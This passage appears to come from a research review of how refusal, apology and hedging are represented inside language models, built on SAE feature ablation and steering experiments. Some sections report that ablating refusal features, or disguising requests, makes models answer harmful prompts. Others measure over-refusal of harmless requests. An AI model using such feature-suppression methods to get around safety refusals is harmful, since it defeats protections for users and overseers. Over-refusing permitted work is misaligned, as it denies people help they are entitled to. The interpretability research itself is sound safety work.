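| Refusal features, when the model answered it | 73% | 40% |
| Refusal features, when the model still refused it | 18% | 10% |
| Harm features, when the model answered it | 49% | 10% |
| Harm features, when the model still refused it | 30% | 5% |

This comparison didn't intervene on the model, so it can't show causation by itself. But the refusal features weakened far more when the disguise succeeded, which fits the suppression results. The harm features in Llama hardly changed, consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that a harm signal can persist while a model complies.

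Suppressing the chosen features also did fairly little damage. Gemma's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, went from 62.2% to 60.1%, and Llama's went from 83.7% to 84.2%. The largest loss on the two reasoning tests was 4.1 points, for Llama on science questions. A general loss of ability therefore doesn't explain why the models stopped refusing, though Llama did become noticeably worse at predicting ordinary replies.

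### Features that switch on when others are gone

Prakash and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Yeo's, studied the same two models. They searched for sets of features whose joint ablation turned a refusal into a harmful answer, and found them for 70% of 861 harmful prompts in Llama and 33% in Gemma. Ablating an equal number of random active features worked on no prompts in Llama and five in Gemma. The comparison somewhat favours the chosen sets, since they were found by searching and each random set was tried only once, but a gap this large is hard to explain by chance.

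Many of the features in these sets were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter. When Prakash and colleagues ablated only the active features, the ablation worked on just 43% of prompts in Llama and 12% in Gemma, even though ablating an inactive feature should do nothing. They found that some of the inactive features switched on once the active ones were gone. Earlier work had called this kind of self-repair the hydra effect.

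Suppose feature A normally produces a refusal, while feature B is inactive whenever A is active but produces the refusal if A is ablated. Ablating either feature alone changes nothing, and only ablating both stops the refusal. A researcher who tested them one at a time would get two null results, even though each feature can produce a refusal. B would probably never be tested, since any shortlist based on activity during refusals would leave it out.

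This makes it hard to call any one feature *the* cause. In an ordinary run, A produces the refusal, but the model would still refuse without A. Likewise, if removing an apology feature leaves refusals in place, the feature may still influence the decision and have a backup. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* deals with this by using "mediates" in a modest sense. A feature mediates a behaviour if changing the feature reliably changes the behaviour, and other features may mediate it too.

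The evidence for true backups is better in Gemma than in Llama. In Llama, nearly three quarters of the dormant features switched on at the marker that opens the text, before the user's request. Attention only brings in information from earlier tokens, so the state at that first position is the same whatever the user asks. A feature that is active only there can't detect harm in the request. It could still affect refusal, because later tokens draw on that position, but its activation may well be a side effect of the ablation. Yeo and colleagues left this position out of their analysis because its activations are abnormally large. In Gemma, the dormant features switched on at a wider range of tokens. Amplifying dormant features also produced refusals in Gemma, as in the meditation example, while in Llama it mostly produced garbled text containing the word "no".

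#### An uncertainty group, and doubtful labels

Prakash and colleagues grouped the 110 features from the first stages of their Llama search by their automatic labels. The group closest to hedging contains three features about uncertainty, which they suggest may correspond to hesitation or ambiguity in refusals. No group covers apology or regret. But 59 features went into a miscellaneous group and 22 concern punctuation, so the labels explain little about why ablating sets of these features works. The three uncertainty features were part of larger sets, so their individual contribution is unknown.

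Another check casts doubt on the labels. Three people looked at the labels and strongest examples for 70 features and judged which kinds of harm each feature concerned. Their majority judgments matched the kinds of harmful prompt that activated the features with only 13.4% accuracy. Prakash and colleagues also cite a finding that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts share only about 30% of their features, so a feature that looks like a cause of refusal in one SAE may have no counterpart in another.

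### What amplifying a refusal feature costs

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien and colleagues tried the opposite intervention, turning a refusal feature up in Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft, to see whether this would make the model safer. From the features active when the model refused the Molotov cocktail request, they picked the one that most consistently raised refusals on 250 prompts from WildGuard's collection. Four other features from the same response also mediated refusal. The other features they list did not, and these are a useful control because they came from the same text. The researchers then fixed the chosen feature at a moderate or high value on every prompt.

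| Phi-3 Mini | Unsteered | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses unsafe prompts (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Refuses safe prompts (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Refuses safe prompts (XSTest) | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

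The average success rate of attacks spread over several turns of conversation also fell, from 55.9% to 32.6% at the high value. This matters for the causal claim because the prompts used to pick the feature did not include these attacks.

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered model's benchmark answers, so refusals didn't cause the drop in the last three rows. The model got more answers wrong, and on MMLU it chose option C much more often than any other. At the high value, its MMLU score was not far above the 25% that guessing would give.

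The drop in benchmark scores seems to come from amplifying SAE features in general, at least with this small dictionary, rather than from a link between refusal and general ability. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by amplifying a feature for Western philosophy, which was also active in the Molotov refusal, and found that it could lower the scores even more. With this feature amplified, the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Amplifying a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar trade-off, raising refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% and lowering the MMLU score from 68.0% to 59.1%.

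Amplification reduced performance far more than the suppression in Yeo and colleagues' experiments did. Differences in models and strengths may explain part of the gap, but another plausible reason is that refusal features have little or no activity on harmless prompts, as Yeo and colleagues report. Suppressing them on those prompts therefore changes almost nothing, whereas fixing one at a high value keeps it active on every arithmetic problem.

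### A decision to refuse, or a broader caution

A feature can raise or lower the number of refusals without representing the decision to refuse. It might make the model more cautious in general, so that it starts refusing borderline requests before clearly harmless ones.

The Phi-3 results look more like caution than a finished decision to refuse. With the feature fixed at the same moderate value on every prompt, the model refused 91% of the unsafe WildGuard prompts and 41% of the safe ones. A finished decision should have produced about the same outcome on every prompt, but the outcome still depended heavily on the request. Compared with the unsteered model, refusals rose by 32 points on the unsafe prompts and 35 points on the safe ones, so the feature didn't help the model tell the two apart.

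Research on over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests, fits this reading. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Safety Representation* (2025) reports that the model's internal states for over-refused prompts lie between those for benign and malicious prompts. A general shift towards caution would make the model refuse these prompts before it refused clearly harmless ones, such as a request for a cake recipe.

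Deng, Nie and colleagues, in *Single Feature Tips the Balance*, added the directions of individual SAE features to Llama 3.1 8B and grouped the features by effect. Those that triggered refusals concerned politics, blame and other negative or sensitive topics. Features for symbols, special characters and non-English text made the model comply with harmful requests. A third group, concerning sentence structure, kept both harmful answers and over-refusal low. *Single Feature Tips the Balance* reports that intervening with a single feature can reduce over-refusal while maintaining safety and general ability.

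This works better as a practical fix than as an account of how refusals arise. Deng and colleagues sorted the features by the scores they wanted to improve, so the benefit has to hold on prompts they didn't use for the sorting. A feature for sentence structure is also unlikely to be what usually makes the model refuse. Adding its direction might move the state away from the border for reasons unrelated to what the feature normally does. Changing refusals by steering with a feature is therefore weaker evidence that the feature normally causes them than many descriptions of "refusal features" suggest.

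The better evidence for features that follow the decision comes from two classifiers. Yeo and colleagues trained one on the activations of their refusal features and the other on the full internal state, using plainly harmful and plainly harmless prompts. They then tested both classifiers on plainly harmful prompts and on disguised harmful ones that the model had answered. The correct label for the disguised prompts was "harmless", because the model had treated them as acceptable.

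| Classifier | Plainly harmful prompts | Disguised prompts the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, refusal features | 88% | 85% |
| Gemma, full state | 85% | 52% |
| Llama, refusal features | 83% | 66% |
| Llama, full state | 97% | 3% |

Both columns matter, because a classifier that called every prompt harmless would score 100% in the last one. In Llama, the classifier using the full state labeled nearly all the disguised prompts harmful, although the model had answered them. The classifier using only the refusal features matched the model's behavior more closely but still got a third of those prompts wrong, so this small set of features may represent a mixture of harm, caution and the decision to refuse.

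## Apology and hedging features when the model lacks an answer

When a model declines because it lacks the answer, the request is usually harmless, so something else must trigger the refusal, such as a date after the training data ended, an unfamiliar name or an internal sign of uncertainty. Hedging is also more appropriate here than in a refusal of a harmful request. If apology or hedging features ever influence the decision to decline, they are likely to do so in these knowledge refusals. Kazei has tested such features in the most detail, mainly in Qwen3-1.7B.

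### Which questions the model declines

Kazei assembled 784 short factual questions on science, history, culture and cinema. Most concern events after the training data ended, and the rest concern either well-known facts or obscure facts that were probably in the training data. Without the obscure questions, nearly every question the model couldn't answer would also mention a recent date.

| Questions | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
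|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure facts | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| Events after the training data ended | 95 | 147 | 246 |
| Total | 235 | 147 | 402 |

The model got 102 obscure facts wrong without once declining to answer. Its refusals therefore seem to depend on whether the question mentions a recent date, not on whether the model knows the answer.

Qwen3-1.7B graded its own replies as correct, refusal or wrong. A second grader, Google's Gemini with web search, agreed with 87% of these grades (κ = 0.78) but classed 38 of the 147 refusals as wrong answers. Some of the refusals assert something false. When asked about the US Treasury Secretary in early 2025, the model replied that "there is no Secretary of the Treasury" as of January 2025, and this counted as a refusal. It also denied that Ridley Scott had made a sequel to *Gladiator*, but without the phrase "As of",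 and that reply counted as wrong. Whether a false reply is graded as a refusal or wrong may therefore depend partly on its wording, which matters here because the features being studied produce wording.

### The features in the refusal direction

Kazei looked for a refusal direction by training a linear classifier to predict, from the model's state at the last prompt token, whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly. The classifier was 89.4% accurate at the last layer. The best classifier that saw only the question reached 82.0%, so most of the accuracy could come from cues such as dates, but the model's state adds information that the question's text doesn't supply. With Gemini's stricter labels, the margin over a classifier based on the question's words fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points.

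The seven refusal-related SAE features mentioned earlier stood out in this direction. They are the features for hedging, official language, polite phrasing, the "As" opener and apology, plus a second feature for "Please" and one for the first person. The hedge feature was active on 82% of refusals and 12% of wrong answers. The apology feature was the weakest of the seven at separating refusals from wrong answers.

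All seven features concern wording, but the model's refusals may involve more than that. This SAE is applied to the output of the last layer, just before it is converted to token probabilities, so we'd expect its features to look like words. It was also trained on the base model. A feature for "this is too recent for me to know" could be in an earlier layer or in the half of the variance that the SAE doesn't capture.

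### Why a refusal opener often fails to produce a refusal

Kazei then added the refusal direction to the state at the last prompt token, once per reply and after the last layer. The test used 30 questions for each original outcome. The table gives the strength of the push as a multiple of the state's average length, and negative numbers mean a push away from refusal.

| Original outcome and measure | −1.2 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
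|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong: reply starts with a refusal opener | 0% | 3% | 10% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong: reply is a refusal | 10% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Refused: reply starts with a refusal opener | 0% | 23% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refused: reply is a refusal | 17% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct: reply starts with a refusal opener | 0% | 0% | 0% | 63% | 100% |
| Correct: reply is correct | 93% | 100% | 100% | 57% | 53% |

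A push of 0.9 made almost every wrong answer begin like a refusal, but only 30% became refusals. In one that did not, the model had originally named Luis Llosa, wrongly, as the director of the film *Emilia Pérez*. Under the push it began "As of 2024" and then named a different wrong director.

The "As" opener feature had the same effect at a lower strength. On 30 questions the model had answered wrongly, a strength of 200 changed none of the first tokens, 400 turned 11 into refusal openers, and 750, less than half the length of the internal state, turned all 30. At 750, 30% of the full replies were refusals. Kazei also forced the reply to start with "As" without changing the internal state, which led to refusals on 37% of the same questions. Forcing "No" led to refusals on 27%.

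These rates are similar because the push occurs after the last layer. Attention at later tokens uses only what enters each layer, so the push can affect the reply only by changing its first token. If that token becomes "As", the rest of the reply is the same as if someone had typed "As" for the model. The rates still differ slightly because the push sometimes produces another opener, such as "There".

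Kazei describes the similar rates as consistent with the push having its whole effect through the first token. That is correct for this intervention, but it would be true of any direction added at this point, so it isn't evidence that refusal is normally determined at the first token.

Changing the first token doesn't change how the model processes the question, and "As of" can introduce either an answer or a refusal. The one-in-three rate therefore measures how often a single opening word is enough to make this model decline a question it would otherwise have answered. This is direct evidence that a feature that controls only the opener can still cause some refusals indirectly.

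A refusal opener can also make an answer wrong without causing a refusal. When the strongest push made the model start with a refusal opener on questions it otherwise answered correctly, 53% of the answers were still correct, 33% were wrong, and at most 14% were refusals.

#### Pushing away from refusal

The reverse push had a larger effect. With a push of −0.3, the model still refused 40% of the questions it had originally refused and answered 53% of them incorrectly. Preventing a refusal rarely produced a correct answer. Three random directions of the same size, and a direction from a classifier trained on shuffled labels, left at least 29 of the 30 refusals in place.

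Since this push, too, can only change the first token, most of these refusals depended on their opening word. If earlier layers had already determined that the model would decline, we'd expect it to decline in other words once "As" was unavailable. It sometimes did. At −0.3, the model refused 40% of the questions but used a listed opener on only 23%. More often, it began with something like "The 2024 Venice Film Festival" and continued as if answering.

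The labels may exaggerate this effect. If the grader labels a false denial as a refusal with "As of" and as a wrong answer without it, then part of the drop reflects only a change of wording. A Claude model blindly regraded 60 altered replies and agreed with the original labels on 85% of them, so mislabelling probably doesn't explain most of the drop.

### The apology and hedge features under intervention

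Kazei pushed the state along the apology feature at the same point, with strengths of 750 and 1,500. This produced no apology openers, but at the higher strength 13 of 30 replies began with "There". Across both strengths, eight of the 60 replies were refusals, and all eight began with "There". This 13% refusal rate was no higher than the highest rate for random directions of similar size. By this test, the feature is active during refusals but doesn't contribute to them.

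The test is narrow, though. The model always chose its most likely token, so the push could have made "Sorry" much more likely without the word appearing. Because the push affects only the first token, the test also couldn't show whether the feature would add an apology later in the reply. An apology feature in an earlier layer would have more ways to influence the model.

Kazei added the apology feature but never ablated it, so we don't know whether any refusals depended on it. Ablating it at this point would probably change little, because it could alter only the first token, which is never an apology in these refusals.

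The hedge feature separated refusals from wrong answers best, but Kazei didn't steer with it. Indirect evidence comes from strong steering along the opener feature, which reduced the hedge feature's activity to zero, yet the replies still began with refusal openers. So at least under steering, the model doesn't need an active hedge feature to write the opener, though the feature could matter for the rest of the sentence.

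### The same test in Gemma and Llama

Kazei repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with its own refusal direction.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals as a share of failures on recent events | 37% | 55% | 98% |
| Words the refusal direction promotes | "As" | "Regret", "Formal", "Alas" | "I", "Given", "As" |
| Where the push occurs | After the last layer | After layer 19 of 26 | After the last layer |
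| Wrong answers that became refusals | 30% | 40% | No clear effect of direction |

The Gemma result in the table is for a push slightly smaller than the state. Random directions of matched sizes produced refusals on 3–20% of the wrong answers. The gap was clearer with a push about a third of the state's length, which produced refusals on 30%, compared with 3–7% for random directions. The Gemma test is also more informative about the refusal decision, because seven further layers can process the change and later tokens can attend to it.

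Pushing Gemma's state toward refusal by about six times the state's own length turned 87% of its wrong answers into refusals. But a push of the same size away from refusal also turned 40% of them into refusals, often after garbled opening words, so part of the 87% is probably due to general disruption. The refusals Gemma gave on its own were also harder to reverse than Qwen's, and at least 26 of 30 remained refusals after pushes away from refusal that were no longer than the state itself.

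Gemma's direction promotes "Regret" and "Alas", so regret may be more closely tied to refusal in that model than in Qwen. But nobody has separated the regret from the rest of the direction, so it might contribute nothing to the refusal.

Llama refused so often that only 12 wrong answers were available for the test. Without any steering, all 12 began with wording typical of a refusal, such as saying that the model wasn't aware of something, and then answered anyway. Strong pushes in either direction turned most of these replies into refusals (75% and 83%), so the size of the push must have mattered more than its direction. A push away from refusal turned three of 15 refusals into answers.

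These experiments come from a single-author preprint, and most of the rates were measured on only 30 questions. For nine refusals out of 30, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 49%, so the rates for typing and pushing could differ more than they appear to. Kazei also didn't systematically verify the reference answers. An automated audit of 400 flagged 22 as wrong or based on a false premise, although such errors would mostly move replies between "correct" and "wrong".

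### Whether declining or answering is the default

Researchers have described two mechanisms that could make a model decline a question it can't answer. The model could decline by default and answer only when it recognises the subject, or it could answer by default and decline only when something marks the question as unanswerable. A made-up answer would mean that something wrongly switched the refusal off in the first case, or that nothing switched it on in the second.

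Kazei favours the second account for Qwen3-1.7B and attributes the first to two earlier studies, one of Gemma 2 and one of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Kazei summarises the Claude study as finding that features for familiar names suppress a refusal that would otherwise occur.

#### Features for known and unknown names

The Gemma evidence comes from Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They collected the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if Gemma got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. At the last token of each name, they scored each SAE feature by its firing rate on unknown names minus its firing rate on known names, the same kind of difference that Joad and colleagues use. They calculated this separately for the four kinds of name and ranked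 each feature by its lowest score, which favours features that respond to unknown names in general over those that respond only to obscure songs, for example. The top-ranked feature was active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and on "Michael Joordan". When they reversed the sign of the score, they found a feature for known names, which was active on "Michael Jordan". The best features were in the middle layers.

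Ferrando and colleagues then intervened on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while it answered 100 questions about unknown names.

| Intervention | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|
| Add the unknown-name feature | Close to 100% refusals for every kind of name |
| Remove the unknown-name direction from the weights | Large drop |
| Add the known-name feature | Slight drop |

Adding the unknown-name feature also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player, and adding the known-name feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown. The researchers added the features at a large strength, about twice the length of the model's internal state, but compared them with ten random features at the same strength. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers counted refusals by matching phrases, so the rates may include replies that open with a disclaimer and then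 answer.

The unknown-name feature is a more likely cause of knowledge refusals than any apology feature so far. It activates depending on the subject of the question, before the model has written anything, and both adding and removing it change how often the model refuses.

The unknown-name feature may cause refusals partly by blocking the answer. Some attention heads in Gemma carry facts about a name to the end of the prompt, and these heads attend less to unknown names. Adding the feature reduced their attention even to familiar names. The model may then decline because it can't retrieve the fact, without the feature directly triggering a refusal. Ferrando and colleagues measured the effects on attention and on refusals in separate experiments, so it isn't clear how much the reduced attention contributes to refusals.

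They also asked the model whether it was sure it knew each name. Adding the unknown-name feature to known names moved the answer towards "No", and adding the known-name feature to unknown names moved it slightly towards "Yes". This suggests that the features affect more than refusal phrases. However, as in Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion test, a feature that only favoured negative words would also favour "No".

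#### What the evidence says about the default

Refusals in Gemma seem to need an active sign that the name is unfamiliar, which is closer to the account Kazei gives for Qwen. If Gemma declined by default unless a known-name feature stopped it, adding that feature should have eliminated most refusals, and removing the unknown-name direction should have left them in place. Ferrando and colleagues found nearly the opposite, and they don't describe declining as Gemma's default in their main analysis.

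The evidence that Qwen answers by default also has gaps. Qwen refused none of the questions about obscure facts, and Kazei found no feature that marks wrong answers. But Kazei searched only one SAE, at the last layer and the last prompt token, while the Gemma features were in middle layers, at the last token of the name. Qwen could have a feature for unfamiliar names that chat training never connected to refusal.

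Differences in refusal rates don't establish whether a model declines by default either. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying popularity, Llama 3.2 3B refused 63% of questions and Qwen3-1.7B refused 1.7%. Kazei therefore groups Llama with the models that decline by default. But a high refusal rate could equally come from a sensitive detector of unfamiliar subjects, and testing that would require the kind of intervention Ferrando and colleagues used.

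How often a model refuses seems to depend more on its training than on its size. Qwen3-4B has more parameters than Llama 3.2 3B but refused only 1.6% of the PopQA questions. Kazei notes that Meta trained Llama 3 to decline questions it tended to answer confidently and wrongly, and says the Qwen3 and Gemma reports describe nothing similar. The claim about Gemma is doubtful, because Ferrando and colleagues quote the Gemma 2 report as saying that the model's training included data that encourages refusals to reduce made-up answers.

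Llama also has a clearer internal signal of whether its answer will be right. On balanced sets of PopQA questions, a classifier using Llama's internal state before the reply beat the best classifier based on the question by 25 points, compared with 4 points for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of Llama's advantage remained when Kazei left out the refusals, so the classifier wasn't just predicting refusals. A model without such a signal would have to rely on cues like dates, as Qwen seems to do.

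### Hedging and actual uncertainty

A hedge is useful to a reader if the model hedges more when it is less certain. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, measured the two separately. They define verbal uncertainty by how much doubt the wording leaves in a listener:

verbal uncertainty = 1 − P(the claim is true, in the listener's view, given the answer)

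"Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" therefore scores higher than "Bournemouth". In practice, a larger language model assigned the scores. For the model's actual uncertainty they used semantic entropy. They sampled several answers to a question, grouped those with the same meaning and computed

semantic entropy = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of probability in each group. If ten equally weighted answers all name the same town, the entropy is 0. If five name one town and five name another, it is about 0.69. Ten replies of "I don't know" also score 0, since they all mean the same thing.

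Ji and colleagues found a direction for verbal uncertainty by taking the difference between the model's mean state on questions that got the most doubtful answers and its mean state on those that got the least doubtful ones. They read the state at the last token of each question. The result is a direction in the residual stream, not an SAE feature. Adding it made answers more doubtful in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and subtracting it made them more assertive. A direction found on one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets.

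Verbal uncertainty, or how doubtful an answer sounds, was only loosely related to semantic entropy. In Llama 3.1 8B the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google) and 0.05 on PopQA. These values probably understate the relation where refusals are common. The model refused 43% of the PopQA questions, and a question it refuses every time has high verbal uncertainty but zero entropy, even though refusing is a sensible response. Ji and colleagues call this an artefact of the measure. The more serious mismatch is that many wrong answers have high entropy but assertive wording.

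They tried to correct this mismatch by adding the direction only where the wording was too confident:

α = semantic uncertainty − verbal uncertainty, with negative values set to zero and an upper limit

Both quantities are on a scale from 0 to 1. An assertive answer (0.2) to a question the model is very unsure about (0.9) gets a push of 0.7, while an answer that already expresses enough doubt gets none. The table averages the results over the three question sets. The last column shows wrong answers with hedges after the push, calculated as all wrong answers minus confident wrong answers. Such answers were rare before the push.

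| Model | Correlation before the push | Confident wrong answers, before and after | Increase in refusals | Wrong answers that now hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 32.4% → 22.3% | 8.8 points | 3.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.28 | 46.9% → 29.1% | 13.4 points | 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.32 | 48.1% → 34.6% | 5.9 points | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.60 | 29.7% → 23.5% | 4.0 points | 3.5% |

Ji and colleagues wanted models to answer with appropriate doubt instead of refusing outright. But in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral, their intervention added more than twice as many refusals as hedged wrong answers. It added more hedged wrong answers than refusals only in Qwen2.5. The share of correct answers fell by about 1 to 2 percentage points in each model.

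A hedging direction can therefore change whether the model answers at all. This may be because doubt and refusal lie on a single scale in these models, with "I don't know" at the far end. It may also be because the researchers built the direction by averaging over the most doubtful replies, which probably included many refusals. That would make the direction partly a knowledge-refusal direction. Comparing hedged answers with plain answers, leaving out refusals, would help distinguish these explanations.

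Random directions also reduced confident wrong answers on the same questions in Llama 3.1 8B. On TriviaQA, the rate fell from 23.3% to 20.1% with a random direction and to 19.0% with the chosen one, so the choice of direction made little difference. On NQ-Open, the rate fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with a random direction and to 26.2% with the chosen one, which is better evidence that the choice matters.

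A model can also represent uncertainty internally without hedging or declining to answer. Ferrando and colleagues excluded refusals and looked for features in the first-generation Gemma 2B chat model that differed between correct and wrong answers. The best feature, measured before the reply began, separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on statements like "the cause of the fire is still under investigation", so it seems to represent something like missing information.

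*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes wrong answers that express uncertainty from confabulations, which show no uncertainty in their wording. Verbal uncertainty worked best for the answers that expressed it, while only signals from the model's internal states had a meaningful effect for confabulations. A hedging feature that mainly tracks wording could therefore easily miss a confabulation.

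### Hesitation in a reasoning model

Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, often inserting "Wait" or "Hmm". These words look like signs of uncertainty, and researchers have traced the features that produce them. The experiments use maths and science problems that the model attempts, so they concern hesitation rather than refusal. They are still a useful comparison because they test whether removing a kind of wording changes how well the model performs.

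Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compared a maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a version that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning transcripts. They wanted features for what this training had changed, so they trained a small sparse network at each layer to approximate the difference between the two MLPs:

reasoning MLP(x) ≈ original MLP(x) + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant

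This gave about 229,000 features in total. The researchers replaced the reasoning model's MLPs with the approximation, which produced a working copy of the model in which they could delete individual features.

In one problem, the copy reached the correct answer, 70, and then wrote "Wait". Hu and colleagues traced the contributions to that word. Most came from features that directly promote hesitation words, and these in turn drew on features that are active only on the chat template. They found no meaningful contribution from the number 70 and no features for checking the answer or expressing uncertainty. Other examples looked similar. The method traces only the features that training added to the MLPs, so a representation of doubt already in the original model could still have contributed.

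Hu and colleagues then deleted the 4,812 features that most strongly promote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively". The rate of "wait" fell from 5.5 to 1.5 per 1,000 tokens. Deleting 811 template features as well lowered it to 0.5 and shortened the average reply from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens. As they acknowledge, the drop in "wait" is unsurprising because they chose features that promote such words. The shorter replies are more informative. Deleting 50,000 random features had a smaller effect.

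They also tested whether the features were enough to cause hesitation by adding them to a version of the model that had the original MLPs and almost never hesitated. The rate of "wait" rose to 0.2 per 1,000 tokens with the template features alone, 1.5 with the hesitation features alone, and 8.2 with both. The two groups evidently work together, so testing either alone would have greatly underestimated its role.

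Deleting both groups did not change accuracy on two sets of maths problems, MATH500 and AMC23, or on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On the fourth benchmark, a harder maths competition called AIME25, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%. That drop is equivalent to only about two of the competition's 30 problems, but it may mean that some of the reconsidering helps on hard problems.

In the actual reasoning model, subtracting the features at full strength made the text incoherent, so Hu and colleagues subtracted them at half strength. The replies again became shorter, and accuracy fell slightly more than in the copy. Removing "wait" thus changed much of what the model wrote next but mostly preserved its final answers. Qwen3-1.7B's knowledge refusals depended more on their wording, since blocking the opening "As" turned most of them into wrong answers.

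## Changing the wording of a refusal while the refusal stays

If the wording of a refusal is separate from the decision to refuse, researchers should be able to change one and leave the other alone. One test is to take requests a model already declines, add a direction from a different kind of refusal to the model's activations, and see whether it still declines but gives a different explanation. Two teams have tried this on Gemma 2 9B, and other researchers have changed the wording of refusals in the training data.

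### Directions for eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues estimated a refusal direction for each of 11 categories. Six concern safety and policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and professional advice that a chatbot isn't qualified to give. Four come from CoCoNot, a set of requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out. These four categories cover tasks the model can't do (such as transcribing audio), questions that treat it as a person, incomplete requests and ambiguous ones. The last consists of XSTest's harmless prompts.

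Each direction is a difference of means between 32 prompts the model should decline and 32 benign ones. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. It reached 0.92 for hate speech and help with crimes, and fell to −0.06 for incomplete requests and XSTest. Fresh samples of prompts from the same category gave directions with average similarities of 0.96 to 0.99, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between categories.

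Joad and colleagues then added each direction while three models responded to the same 200 prompts, half of which a model should decline. At the strengths used for the main results, Gemma refused at least 92% of the prompts in each half, whichever direction they added. They conclude that the directions act as a single control for how often the model refuses, and differ mainly in how it refuses.

Joad and colleagues acknowledge that refusal rates have little room to differ between directions when the model refuses nearly everything. Lower strengths are more informative. Each table cell gives Gemma's refusal rate on prompts it should decline, then on benign ones.

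| Direction | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 98% / 66% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Questions that treat the model as a person | 95% / 38% | 100% / 66% | 100% / 97% |
| Incomplete requests | 92% / 38% | 94% / 47% | 98% / 88% |

The directions produce clearly different rates at the same strength. But the crime direction at strength 30 gives almost the same pair of rates as the person direction at strength 60, as we'd expect if both moved the same control by different amounts. The results vary more in the other models. Adding the direction for incomplete requests produced refusal rates of 65% and 70% in Llama 3 8B, but left Qwen 7B at about 50%, which was meant to be the test set's refusal rate before any direction was added.

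The results at strength 10, the weakest setting, are hard to interpret. All 11 directions gave refusal rates of 89–97% on prompts Gemma should decline and only 20–29% on benign ones. The unsteered rates were supposed to be 50% on both, and a refusal direction shouldn't halve the refusals of benign prompts, so the true unsteered rates may have been different.

Similar refusal rates also don't establish a shared mechanism, because unrelated mechanisms that each make the model more cautious could produce similar rates. Wollschläger and colleagues found independent refusal directions, which is evidence against a single mechanism.

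### The reason a steered model gives

Joad and colleagues measured how the model refuses by having a language model classify the reason given in each steered reply. They used 25 prompts per direction, all of which the unsteered model already declined. The table shows the most common result and its share of the replies.

| Direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | Safety (88%) | Safety (92%) | Safety (100%) |
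| Questions that treat the model as a person | Inability (100%) | Safety (48%) | Safety (64%) |
| Tasks the model can't do | Inability (100%) | Unclear request (40%) | Inability (84%) |
| Incomplete requests | Unclear request (76%) | Unclear request (60%) | Not a refusal (60%) |

The reason Gemma gives for refusing depends largely on which direction is added. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, it replied under one direction that stealing is illegal and immoral. Under the direction for incomplete requests, it replied, "I can't understand what you're saying." The question is clear, so the steering must have produced this explanation. The effect is weaker in Llama and Qwen, where several non-safety directions mostly produced safety reasons.

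The apology doesn't follow the stated reason as closely. Joad and colleagues print one steered reply for each of 11 directions. Five replies open with "I'm sorry" and two more include it later. These seven include replies that cite safety, inability and an unclear request. The other four contain no apology, and they also include safety and inability refusals. One example per direction is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that the apology is a separate part of the wording.

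The categories also differ in subject matter, so a direction might reflect the topic of its prompts instead of a type of refusal. Joad and colleagues tested this in Gemma by rewriting the 32 prompts behind a direction to invite a different kind of refusal on the same subject, then rebuilding the direction. After they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's capabilities, the steered model cited inability in 26 of 50 replies, compared with 6 without steering. Rewriting safety prompts to be unclear, or to ask for an unsupported medium, had no measurable effect. Rewriting the non-safety prompts as safety requests raised the number of safety reasons from 26 to between 30 and 33.

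These changes are mostly small, though the comparison with an unsteered model probably understates the last one. The original inability directions had pushed nearly all of Gemma's replies towards inability, so getting 30 or more safety reasons from rewritten prompts is a larger shift than the rise from 26. The experiment supports the claim that directions carry information about the type of refusal, but it doesn't rule out that topic also contributes.

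### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues used SAE features to explain how different directions could have such similar effects. They describe a core of features that recur across all 11 categories and a tail of features specific to a style or topic. A direction would then combine core features, which raise refusal rates, with tail features, which affect the form of the refusal.

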